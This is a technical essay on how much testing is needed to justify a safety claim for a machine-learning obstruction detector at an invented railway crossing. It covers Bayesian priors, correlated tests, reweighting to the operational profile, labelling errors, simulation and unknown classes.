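1. The assessor states a few beliefs. Developers usually aim for a lower rate than the one they have to prove, so suppose that their goal is a miss rate ε of 1 in 10,000. The assessor is 90% confident that they have reached it, and θ stands for this figure. The assessor is also certain that the miss rate is not below some tiny floor, because no camera is perfect.

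2. Infinitely many priors are consistent with these beliefs. The 90% could be anywhere between the floor and the goal, and the other 10% anywhere above the goal.

3. Among them, the assessor looks for the prior that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. If the camera misses nothing, that prior has only two points. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, since a camera that only just meets the goal is the good camera least likely to pass. The 10% goes just above the claimed limit *p*, since the bad camera most likely to pass is one that is barely too bad.

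4. The assessor updates this prior with the results. After *n* closures without a miss, the confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Any other prior that fits the stated beliefs gives at least as much confidence. With the figures above, confidence reaches 95% after 830 obstructed closures, compared with 2,995 for the classical test.

An assessor who already thinks the camera is probably good needs less evidence from the tests. To reach odds of 19 to 1 that the camera is good, an assessor who starts at 9 to 1 needs tests that multiply the odds by a little more than two, while one who starts at 1 to 9 needs tests that multiply them by 171.

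| Prior confidence that the camera misses at most 1 in 10,000 | Obstructed closures without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | none |

The conservative assessor needs more tests than the classical formula requires if their prior confidence is below about 56%. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

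An assessor who has stated a belief only about the goal of 1 in 10,000 cannot reach any confidence in a stricter claim, such as 1 in 20,000, however many tests are run, because that belief is consistent with every good camera having a miss rate between the two. Claims close to the goal also need many tests. To support 1.1 in 10,000, the 90% assessor needs about 75,000 closures without a miss, while the classical test needs about 27,000.

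Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for confidence in a limit on the failure rate differs from the worst-case prior for the expected failure rate, and that an assessor who uses one in place of the other will be too optimistic.

### The price of one failure

The floor has no effect until the camera's first miss, when the worst-case prior moves the 90% from the goal to the floor. A camera that misses 1 in a million would almost never have produced that miss, so the miss is strong evidence for the bad camera. With a floor of 1 in a million, the assessor who needed 830 closures needs about 7,660 in total, and with a floor of 1 in a billion, about 14,600. The exact binomial bound requires 4,742.

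The effect on cars is similar. Suppose 43 people have died and the claim is that the death rate is 20% below that of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 79 billion miles to support the claim, while one who starts by treating every death rate as equally likely needs 6.4 billion. The assessor needs the extra miles because of the floor. With the same floor and less prior confidence, an assessor would need even more.

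The number of tests also depends on the type of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, and the claim is an upper limit on the combined rate of both errors. Before the test, the assessor is 90% confident that this rate is at most about 1.09 in ten billion decisions. The test has to make the assessor 95% confident in a slightly higher limit.

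While the monitor makes no errors, it does not matter whether the log distinguishes false alarms from misses. Now suppose that it makes one error after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. The number of further correct decisions that the assessor needs to get back to 95% depends on what the log contains and what the assessor believes:

| What the assessor has | Further correct decisions needed |
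|---|---|
| The fact that an error occurred, but not its type | about 10 billion |
| The type of error, and a floor for the rate of each type | about 10 trillion |
| The type of error, and a floor only for the combined rate | no number is enough |

The assessor in the last row never regains confidence. A floor for the combined rate leaves open the possibility that a good monitor makes only misses. In that case, if the one error is a false alarm, only a bad monitor could have produced it, so confidence falls to zero and no later success can raise it.

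The extra belief in the middle row avoids this. The assessor states that neither type of error can be rarer than some tiny rate, which Salako and Muhammad set at 1 in 10¹⁵. A false alarm from a good monitor is then very unlikely but no longer impossible. It can still be about 100,000 times less likely than one from a bad monitor, and further testing has to make up for that factor. The testing takes so long because the good and bad monitors in the worst case have almost the same combined error rate, so each correct decision does little to show which one is being tested.

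An assessor who pools the two types of error doesn't face this difficulty, because in the pooled log an error looks about equally likely from a monitor just inside the limit and one just outside it, and confidence soon returns. Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees the worst case only for the evidence and statistical model it is given, so using the worst possible prior doesn't ensure a cautious result. Leaving out the types of error changes both the evidence and the model, and in this example the calculated amount of testing is a thousand times too small.

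If nobody recorded the types of error, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. Two errors, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. Recording the types is better, but it takes work. When a monitor has made the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so somebody has to reconstruct it from the log. At the invented crossing, staff would notice most false alarms because trains would stop for no reason. A miss that hurt nobody would go unnoticed unless somebody reviewed the recordings labelled "clear".

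Salako and Muhammad use illustrative error rates and assume that the reviewers always judge correctly which errors occurred. The assessor who never recovers is also an extreme case, since few people would believe that a classifier might never raise a false alarm. But the calculation includes that possibility unless the assessor explicitly rules it out.

### When the tests are not independent

Every number so far depends on the tests being independent. If the 2,995 obstructed closures all came from one sunny fortnight, or if a third of them involved the same farmer leading the same cows across, they amount to far fewer than 2,995 independent tests. Counting each video frame as a test would overstate the number even more.

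Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to include doubt about whether the tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the probability that one failure directly follows another. The tests are independent if the two are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher. The assessor states how likely each possibility is, and the method again finds the worst prior consistent with those beliefs.

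Even a slight suspicion of clustering can greatly weaken the claim that a set of tests supports. In one example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of at most 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor gives clustering a probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

If testing continues without a failure, confidence in the claim eventually starts to fall, and in the limit it reaches zero. Salako and Zhao explain that a long run without failures can occur because the software is good or because something is preventing failures from showing up, such as a run of easy cases or a scoring fault that hides them. Even good software with a tiny failure rate should fail sooner or later, so after enough tests without a failure, the second explanation becomes the more likely one.

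A few isolated failures can therefore help, because they show that the test can reveal a failure. Confidence can then approach certainty, though only after many more successes. Consecutive failures require more testing than the same number spread out. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor began with at least as much confidence in clustering as in the developers' goal, the conservative confidence is zero however long the testing goes on.

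Software that may contain no faults is an exception, because a clean run of any length could be the result of a perfect program. Salako and Zhao apply this exception to the simple protection systems of nuclear reactors, but nobody can plausibly claim that a trained classifier has no faults. Their results are worst cases, and they cite classical work in which mild clustering barely changes the bound. The practical answer is to gather evidence against the worrying explanations before starting a long test. At the crossing, testers could cover the lens during a few obstructed closures and check that the scoring records the misses.

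### Proving part and sampling the rest

Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of tests by proving part of the result. Their tool, DiSE, divides a program's possible inputs into regions according to which branches of the program they follow. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the program behaves correctly on every input in a region. A region needs tests only if the proof fails, in which case the tool runs the program on random inputs from that region.

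If the limit is one failure in a billion runs, random testing alone needs about three billion runs without a failure. If the solver's proof covers all but a share *w* of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur in use, the number falls to *w* times three billion. That is three million runs when *w* is one in a thousand, and 3,000 when it is one in a million.

Ray and Thakkar tried the tool on 126 benchmark programs. It determined the failure rate exactly for 59, compared with 51 for a method using proof alone. Plain random testing never gave an exact answer, but its typical margin of error was smaller (0.0005 against 0.0030). This was because many of the programs rarely failed and were easy to test by sampling.

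The method needs a known probability for each input and a program that works with whole numbers. Neither condition holds for a network that processes camera images. At the invented crossing, DiSE might help with the ordinary code that combines the camera and radar outputs and sets the signal, but the camera's miss rate would still have to come from tests.

### Where can the prior confidence come from?

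In the last row of the table of prior confidences, an assessor who is already 95% confident that the camera meets the stricter goal needs no tests. This result is awkward because conservative Bayesian inference makes the best use of a belief but gives no way to check whether the belief is reasonable.

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with what proportion of similar systems that went through similar checks turned out to be as good as their developers intended. This is a sound approach, but the zero-failure formula applies here too. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems meet their goal, an assessor needs 29 comparable systems that all did. Each would need enough operating experience to show that it missed at most 1 in 10,000. A young technology is unlikely to have such a record.

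The assessor can also ask experts. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal interview methods, in which experts see the independent test results, the robustness analyses and the development records, and say how surprised they would be by various outcomes. Nuclear risk assessors have used such methods where they had little data. These interviews make a judgement open to inspection and less prone to known biases, but they do not turn it into a measurement. If clean results from the verification tests helped to persuade the experts, those results can't also be part of the 830 closures, because the same evidence would count twice.

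The floor also needs evidence. For a pedestrian detector, Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 leading detectors on six datasets, in which errors persisted. This makes it reasonable to rule out a perfect detector, but it gives little basis for choosing between a floor of 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. At the crossing, that choice nearly doubles the testing needed after one miss.

The most convincing source of high prior confidence is outside the model. Zhao and colleagues justify 90% for their cars by relying on simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. This supports confidence in the whole car, not in its trained components. For the invented crossing, a simple and thoroughly verified radar could also justify high prior confidence in the complete system. The camera has no such support, and its earlier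 record of 20 misses in 200 is a reason for low confidence. Its assessor should therefore show the required number of closures for a range of prior confidences, and use 830 only if there is evidence for 90% prior confidence.

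## Do the tests resemble real use?

The 119 clean closures support a miss rate of 2.5% at the invented crossing only if they are a random sample of the obstructions that occur in service. Otherwise, the formulas still give a valid bound, but it applies to the testers' mix of closures and may be far from the rate in service.

Suppose the camera misses 0.5% of obstructions by day and 5% at night. Testers prefer to work in daylight, so 90% of their obstructed closures are in the daytime, and they measure a miss rate of about 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%, well within the budget of 2.5%. But if half of the real obstructions occur at night, the rate in service is 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.75%, which is over budget. More tests with the same mix of day and night would make the testers more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

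Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a similar example with software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while reversing the numbers gives 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability also depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

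### Reweighting and what it costs

If the testers recorded whether each closure took place by day or at night, they can correct afterwards for a mix that differs from real use. They calculate the miss rate in each condition, multiply it by that condition's share of real obstructions, and add the results.

Suppose the test covered 2,000 obstructed closures, 1,800 by day and 200 at night, and the camera missed 9 by day and 10 at night. Weighting day and night equally gives the correct miss rate of 2.75%, but most of that figure comes from the night-time rate, which rests on only 200 closures. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is about 0.78 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for 2,000 closures in the right mix. The estimate is only as precise as one from about 445 representative closures. If the camera had missed nothing, the 95% upper bound on the miss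 rate would be 0.74%, compared with 0.15% for 2,000 closures in the right mix, because any misses the test didn't reveal could all be at night.

An unbalanced test can also give a more precise estimate than a representative one. If the testers had held 1,500 of the 2,000 closures at night, the standard error after reweighting would be 0.32 points, the same as from about 2,570 representative closures. Extra tests are most useful at night because results vary more then.

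Reweighting cannot help with a condition that nobody tested. Wiesbrock therefore requires tests in every class of situation that occurs with more than negligible probability. He also warns that testers must recalculate the statistical confidence after changing the weights.

The weights also need evidence. They have to describe obstructed closures, and one crossing has only about 36 of these a year. Suppose staff log the first 20, which takes about 200 days, and 8 of them are at night. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language models, argues that with a log this small an assessor can rarely defend any single prior belief about use. It adopts the imprecise Dirichlet model, which fixes how many observations the prior counts for and then considers every such prior. If the prior counts for two observations, the expected share of night-time obstructions is between 8/22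 and 10/22, or 36% to 45%. The camera's miss rate is then between 2.14% and 2.55%, so it may or may not be within budget. Sampling error makes the range wider, since 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

Safety case writers can instead work out what share of obstructions can occur at night without making the claim false. With these miss rates, the camera misses no more than 2.5% of obstructions as long as no more than 44% of them occur at night. The writers can state this limit as an assumption, and staff can check it in service.

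### When the average passes and a group fails

An accurate average error rate can still be the wrong claim for a safety case, because it can hide a much higher rate for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detection system is allowed to miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million people with dark skin, which is 200 times as often and twice the limit. If the two groups are equally common, the average is still almost exactly at the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the system has to meet the limit for each group separately. Face matching at borders raises the same issue.

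Separate claims for day and night at the invented crossing would take 119 clean closures each, or 238 in total. Dividing them further by four kinds of weather and three classes of obstruction would make 24 groups and require 2,856 closures. Testers can't keep dividing, so the author has to decide which groups need their own claim. A farmer who moves cows only after dark faces the 5% rate whatever the average is, which is a good reason to make a separate claim for night.

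### Building a model of the environment

A real railway has thousands of combinations of conditions beyond day and night. Wiesbrock describes them with a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology formally lists the things that can occur in an environment, with their properties and relationships, and Wiesbrock adds how often each occurs. He demonstrates the method on automatic train operation.

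1. The team lists the track, signals, roads, vehicles and weather, and divides each property into a few classes. Wind, for example, can be strong, moderate, weak or calm. Every real situation then belongs to exactly one combination of classes.

2. For each property on its own, the team records how often each class occurs. Each season makes up a quarter of the year. German wind speeds follow a known statistical curve, so a formula can replace a table.

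3. The team describes how properties depend on each other. It does not snow in warm weather, temperatures peak around midday, and high-speed lines have gentler curves. A noise setting controls how strictly each relationship holds.

4. Software calculates how often the combinations occur. It looks for frequencies that reproduce every figure from step 2 and stay as close as possible to the relationships from step 3. It stores the result as a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each property depending on the properties above it.

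5. The software draws combinations at random according to these frequencies and fills in exact values. A "fast" vehicle, defined as one travelling at 50 to 150 km/h, might get a speed of 87 km/h. A simulator can then turn the description into images.

In principle, the team should keep dividing the classes until the model is about equally likely to fail on any situation in a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice, but argues that a rough statistical model is better than none. In his earlier experiments, rough models gave better results than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of properties regardless of how often they occur.

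The method also has rules for when to stop testing. One of them gives the number of tests as

n ≥ [z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p − p₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the permitted failure rate and *p* is the lower rate that the developers expect. The risk of rejecting a model that performs as expected is α, and the risk of accepting one whose failure rate equals the limit is β. The *z* values come from the bell curve and are 1.645 for a risk of 5%. For the invented camera, with a limit of 2.5%, an expected rate of 1.25% and both risks at 5%, the formula requires 1,237 obstructed closures. That is about ten times the 119 closures in the shorter test, which a camera this good would usually fail.

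Wiesbrock's other rule is less suitable for safety. The number of tests it requires is (*z*/*d*)² times the measured failure rate, where *d* is the permitted margin of error. If the model has not failed yet, the measured rate is zero and the rule requires no tests. The exact binomial bound doesn't have this problem.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the method because the software calculates the frequencies of combinations that perhaps nobody has observed. Suppose that half of the obstructions at the invented crossing occur at night and 10% occur in fog. Anywhere from none to all of the foggy ones could occur at night. If the camera missed 30% of obstructions in night-time fog, this combination alone would add between 0 and 3 percentage points to the miss rate, and the whole budget is 2.5%. Somebody therefore has to count how often night and fog coincide.

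The method has had only exploratory use so far. The German research project AI-LOK used a rudimentary railway model to generate test cases for simulators. The demonstration model leaves out all dependencies between moving objects, such as drivers slowing down near a crossing. Wiesbrock has not yet compared the method with conventional ones on a concrete AI system.

### Dividing the input space into cells

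Dong and colleagues start from collected data instead of a list of named conditions. To show how they estimate λ, the probability of misclassifying a random input, they use an artificial problem that Siemens Mobility set, in which a model classifies points in a square. The points could represent red and green traffic lights.

1. They divide the square into cells that are smaller than the shortest distance between two points with different labels. That distance is 0.004013, so they make the cells 0.004 wide, which gives a grid of 250 by 250.

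2. They estimate how often each cell occurs by smoothing the collected points into a continuous density.

3. They estimate the error rate in each cell by having the model classify random points there. The known points in a cell supply the correct label. If there are none, the model's own majority answer counts as correct. If the known points have different labels, the error rate is set to 100%.

4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results, which gives λ. The uncertainty in the individual estimates carries over into an upper bound on λ.

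Images would need far too many cells, so Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers (8 for handwritten digits and 16 for small photographs). They estimate frequencies from these lists and test a sample of regions around known images. They also try adversarial training, which means training the model on images altered to mislead it.

| Task | Training | Error on ordinary test set | Estimated λ |
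|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | ordinary | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, sparse data | ordinary | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Handwritten digits | ordinary | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits | adversarial | 2.12% | 0.02% |
| Small photographs | ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs | adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the two measures disagree about which model is better, and the answer depends on whether small random changes to the pixels resemble what happens in service. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs within a region are equally likely, and say that a safety case has to justify this assumption.

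The first two rows are more worrying. In the first, the 97.5% upper bound on λ is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, yet the error rate on the ordinary test set is almost four times as high. If the test points came from the same operational profile, their error rate would estimate λ directly, so the two figures should roughly agree. Step 3 may be one reason for the gap. If the model is consistently wrong throughout a cell with no known points, its majority answer is wrong too, and the method counts every error there as a success. Dong and colleagues concede that they make a strong assumption if such regions exist. The upper bound accounts only for uncertainty in the estimates, so it doesn't reflect the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

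In their case study of a simulated underwater vehicle, which recognises six objects such as pipes and oil barrels, adversarial training improved the estimated reliability. They report that adversarial training could do harm on a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, where the model's mean average precision on test images fell from 0.99 to 0.80. They also used their method to estimate the reliability of a tool that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients, and the estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. But that tool has only 11 inputs, while each underwater image consists of nearly 200,000 numbers.

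The method also assumes that the collected data represent real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that training data often don't, because developers collect similar amounts of every class. They suggest reweighting the data with help from experts, and note that estimating the profile requires no labels. This helps less at the invented crossing, where somebody still has to find the few obstructed closures among the empty ones. The method seems most useful as a second estimate alongside an ordinary test, because a large gap between the two is a sign that an assumption has failed.

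### Wrong labels, copied images and reused tests

Even with the right mix of conditions, a test set can give a wrong error rate if some of its labels are wrong. Suppose reviewers label a million ordinary closures, of which 1,000 are obstructed, and wrongly mark 1 in 10,000 of the empty ones as obstructed. This adds about 100 closures to the obstructed group. The camera correctly labels them "clear", but each counts as a miss. A camera that really misses 0.5% of obstructions therefore appears to miss about 9.5%.

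Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. If the camera misses a man in a dark coat at night, a reviewer can easily miss him too. Suppose the camera misses 50 of 1,000 night-time obstructions, and the reviewers mark 15 of those 50 as empty. The measured miss rate is then 35 out of 985, or 3.6% instead of 5%. A second reviewer would catch careless slips but might miss the same man. Comparing the labels with a separate record, such as the radar's, is a better check.

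**Near-duplicates** are test images that closely resemble training images, such as neighbouring frames of the same video. A model can do well on them by memorising the training images. Suppose 40% of the obstructed closures in the test are near-duplicates, and the camera misses none of these but 4% of new obstructions. The measured miss rate is 2.4%, just inside the budget, but the rate in service will be 4%. Shuffling all the images before dividing them into training and test sets makes near-duplicates likely. Keeping all images from the same day in one set is safer, or all images from the same crossing if the claim covers many crossings.

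**Reusing a test set** gives a bad model several chances to pass. Suppose developers try 20 versions of the camera, each with a miss rate of exactly 2.5%, on the same 119 obstructed closures. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Versions of the same model tend to make the same errors, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. If the testers allow for 20 attempts from the start, they need 237 obstructed closures without a miss instead of 119. This correction works only if the developers learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. If the developers see which closures the camera missed and train it on similar ones, the testers need new data.

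### Staged and simulated obstructions

Real obstructions are so rare that testers have to stage or simulate most of them. Testers know the correct label for a staged obstruction, but a volunteer in work clothes standing upright in the middle of the crossing is easier to detect than somebody who has fallen between the rails.

For simulation, Dong and colleagues name three conditions. The developers must be able to justify how realistic it is, it must cover enough scenarios, and there must be some real tests to validate it. For the last of these, testers could recreate real closures in the simulator and compare the camera's two answers for each one. The important figure is *d*, the share of obstructions that the camera detects in the simulator but misses in reality, because

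real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + *d*

By the rule of three, showing that *d* is below 1% takes about 300 real closures in which this never happens. The same number of real closures without a miss would show directly that the real miss rate is below 1%, so a simulator saves no real tests by this argument alone. It can save them if the testers also assume that *d* stays the same for the next version of the camera, or at crossings where they made no comparison. Each assumption needs its own evidence. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of formal reasoning about how synthetic and real results align, and describes it as a first step towards statistically defensible claims.

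### Are hard cases worth more than typical ones?

Many engineers would rather look for difficult situations than sample typical ones. *SceML* (2021), which presents a tool for describing traffic scenarios, cites an estimate that almost 8 billion kilometres of test driving would be needed, close to RAND's five billion miles. It proposes constructing critical situations instead.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, define a good test dataset as one that exposes a model's defects. They begin with an ordinary dataset, look for conditions it covers poorly, and add examples of them. They treat a drop in measured performance as a sign that the additions are useful. In their experiments, a model missed 3.33% of German stop signs, but 32.6% when they added artificial snow to the images. They altered existing images because collecting new ones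 is laborious, and they leave open whether synthetic data are an acceptable substitute.

The best argument for this approach is that a representative sample seldom contains rare hazards. If 1 obstruction in 1,000 at the invented crossing is a person lying down, 119 representative closures have only an 11% chance of including one. A camera that always missed such people could still meet its budget, since they would add only 0.1 percentage points to its miss rate. One staged closure would probably reveal the fault, and the developers might be able to fix it easily. A developer who has to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable should therefore look for hard cases even when the average rate is acceptable.

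However, these results do not give an overall error rate for real use. The 32.6% miss rate applies only to images with artificial snow. If the model did equally badly in real snow, and 1% of signs were seen in snow, it would miss 3.6% of signs overall. If 20% of signs were seen in snow, it would miss 9.2%.

Coverage measures can also be misleading. For a second model, which marks railway tracks in images, Sahu and Carlan found that the test set covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. But fog was not one of the weather labels, and the set had no images with fog. When they added artificial fog, the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. They also point out that a pair counts as covered if the set has a single image of it. If the model succeeds on that one image, the result shows, with 95% confidence, only that its miss rate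 for that pair is below 95%.

Hard cases are therefore good evidence that a model has a particular weakness, or that the developers have fixed one. To support an error rate, testers need to know how often each scenario occurs and run enough tests in each. They can then multiply each scenario's error rate by its frequency and add the results, as in reweighting. In a 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues address this missing statistical basis by modelling the probability of failure in each scenario, and find that neither testing by scenario nor testing by distance is better in every case. Similarly, in the reweighting example, concentrating tests on the night made the estimate more precise, while concentrating them on the day made it much less precise. But testers can't test or weight a scenario that nobody has thought of, so the estimate leaves it out.

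## What if an input belongs to no class on the list?

The component at the invented crossing must assign every input to one of four classes, and none of them fits a fallen tree. If it classifies the tree as "vehicle", the train stops and the mistake does no harm, but if it classifies it as "clear", the train hits the tree.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), distinguishes unknown classes from changes in how familiar things look. An unknown class is a kind of input that occurs in use but is not on the model's list. A model whose only classes are dog and cat could correctly classify a dog in a raincoat, but neither class is correct for a fox.

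A model's confidence score is a poor guide to whether an input belongs to any class on its list. A typical classifier divides 100% among the listed labels, so 99% for "clear" means only that "clear" fits much better than "person", "vehicle" or "animal". Du (2025) explains in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* that ordinary training minimises errors only on familiar data, and that the resulting models are known to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

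### How the list spreads through the safety case

Developers write the list of labels, and testers usually reuse it. A reviewer labelling recordings for the test set might find one that shows a fallen tree, but have only the model's four labels to choose from. The reviewer might discard the recording as unusable, which leaves the test without any trees. Or the reviewer might label it "clear" because it shows no person, vehicle or animal. If the model also labels it "clear", the test counts a dangerous error as a correct answer. Adding more recordings labelled this way would not reveal the problem.

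The confusion matrix also leaves out trees, because it has rows only for the labels on the list. If the safety team uses the matrix to list what can go wrong, the hazard analysis will leave out trees too.

Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg propose a safety case for traffic-sign recognition in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*. They examine how similar the target classes are, rate how vulnerable the model is to each possible mix-up, and demand stronger evidence against the riskier mix-ups. This is much better than relying on overall accuracy. But every mix-up they consider is between two signs on the list, so a new type of sign, or an advertisement that resembles a sign, needs a separate argument. At the crossing, the team would have to begin by asking what could end up on the rails.

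### Adding the missing row

The total miss rate has two parts:

total miss rate = share of known inputs × their miss rate + share of unknown inputs × their miss rate

Suppose the camera misses 1% of people, vehicles and animals in a well-designed test. In service, 2% of obstructions belong to none of these classes, and the camera labels half of those "clear".

| What is on the crossing | Share of obstructions | Labelled "clear" | Contribution to the miss rate |
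|---|---|---|---|
| Person, vehicle or animal | 98% | 1% | 0.98% |
| Anything else | 2% | 50% | 1.00% |
| All obstructions | 100% | | 1.98% |

The real miss rate is almost twice the measured one. The camera still passes, because the miss rate allowed when it is used with the radar was 2.5%. If it missed all the unlisted obstructions instead of half of them, its total miss rate would be 2.98% and the camera would fail.

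Without the radar, the limit on the miss rate was 0.1%, and the unlisted obstructions alone would produce a rate ten times that. Even if the testers ran 2,995 closures with people, vehicles and animals without a miss, or ten times as many, the total miss rate would still be at least 1%. Once the known classes have a low miss rate, the engineers gain more from studying the unknown ones than from testing the known ones further.

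### How common are the missing kinds?

If staff describe every obstruction in their own words instead of choosing from the model's labels, they can count the ones that fit no label. Suppose the labels are people, vehicles and animals, and 60 of 3,000 logged obstructions are none of these. The unlisted share is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.5% to 2.6%.

Developers can add the kinds in the log to the model's list and test them. They can't do that for kinds that nobody has recorded yet, but they can estimate how common these are. A statistical method that Irving Good published in 1953, and that also bears Alan Turing's name, estimates the chance that the next animal a naturalist observes will belong to a new species. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, apply it to classifiers. If *M*₁ is the number of kinds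 that occur exactly once among *n* observations, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ *M*₁ / *n*

If 12 kinds of obstruction, such as a mattress or a shopping trolley, each occur exactly once in the log of 3,000 obstructions, the chance that the next obstruction is of a new kind is about 12/3,000, or 0.4%. This estimate comes from comparing each obstruction in the log with the other 2,999. Only 12 are of a kind that does not appear among the others.

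In this example, the 2% of obstructions that are of unlisted kinds consists of about 1.6% whose kinds appear in the log and 0.4% whose kinds do not. If the camera worked alone and missed all of that 0.4%, its miss rate would be four times its limit of 0.1%, even if it caught every obstruction of a kind that staff had recorded.

The estimate depends on several assumptions, and each can fail at a real crossing.

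The observations have to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the next one comes from the same source as the rest. One crossing has about 36 obstructions a year, so staff would need more than 80 crossings to log 3,000 in a year. The 0.4% then applies to the crossings as a group, and the figure for a crossing beside a furniture depot may be quite different. The estimate also fails if something new becomes common after the log ends, as electric scooters did in many cities.

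Staff must also decide what counts as a kind. A sofa and a mattress may each be a single entry if staff log them separately, but not if they log both as "furniture". If staff logged everything unlisted as "object", the log would have no single entries and the estimate would be zero, even though the objects at the crossing were the same.

Finally, the log has to be complete. If the camera labels a mattress "clear" and the train pushes it aside, perhaps nobody writes it down. The kinds of object that the camera misses most often would then be the most likely to be absent from the log. Even a complete log gives only a rough estimate, because a count of 12 can easily be a third higher or lower by chance.

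### Answering with a set of labels

Xie and colleagues use the same idea to build a classifier with a guarantee. They start from conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. For each label *y*, the software assumes that *y* is correct and calculates how unusual the input would then look. It compares this score with the scores of *n* labelled examples:

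p(*y*) = (1 + number of examples that look at least as unusual) / (*n* + 1)

The set includes every label *y* with p(*y*) above a chosen α. If α is 10% and the data are exchangeable, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.

This guarantee assumes that the correct label is on the list. If it is not, no set drawn from the list can contain it. In one example that Xie and colleagues calculate, the source has so many classes that, after 100 observations, the next one has a 50% chance of belonging to a new class. The sets then contain the correct label at most 50% of the time, although their nominal rate is 90%.

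The remedy is an extra label, which Xie and colleagues call the "joker", that stands for every class not yet seen. The software leaves the joker out only if there is enough evidence that the input is not of a new kind. The test for this uses the rare kinds in the log as stand-ins for the kinds missing from it. The simplest version uses only the log and calculates (*M*₁ + 1)/(*n* + 1), which in the example is 13/3,001, or about 0.43%. A better version also uses the image. If the new obstruction resembles the familiar ones more closely than any of the 12 single entries did, the value falls to 1/3,001, which is stronger evidence for leaving the joker out.

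The designer has to divide α between errors about new classes and ordinary classification errors. In experiments with artificial data and with photographs of 2,000 celebrities, the sets with the joker reached their target rates of 90% and 80%. Ordinary conformal sets fell short when many test inputs belonged to new classes. The face experiment resembles a search against a watchlist, where most travellers are not on the list.

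For a safety case, the guarantee covers less than it seems to, because it is an average over all inputs. Suppose α is 5% and the designer reserves 0.43% of it for new kinds. The simple version of the test then allows the software to leave the joker, the label that stands for any new kind, out of every set. The sets then never include the correct label for an obstruction of a new kind, but the guarantee still holds because such obstructions are rare.

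Exchangeability is necessary here too, as it is for the estimate of 0.4%. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that their automatic way of dividing α may break the formal guarantee, although the method still reached its targets in their experiments.

### Letting the model answer "unknown"

A simpler approach is rejection, in which the component scores how unfamiliar an input is and outputs "unknown" if the score exceeds a threshold. The signal at the crossing would then stay red.

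A rejection rule needs two error rates of its own, one for how often it accepts unknown inputs and one for how often it rejects known ones. Suppose one threshold catches 90% of the unlisted obstructions that the camera would otherwise label "clear", but also rejects 1% of empty crossings. The total miss rate falls from 1.98% to 1.08%, but a crossing with 100 closures a day has one needless stop a day. A more tolerant threshold might cause only one needless stop in 100 days but catch only 40% of these obstructions, which leaves a miss rate of 1.58%.

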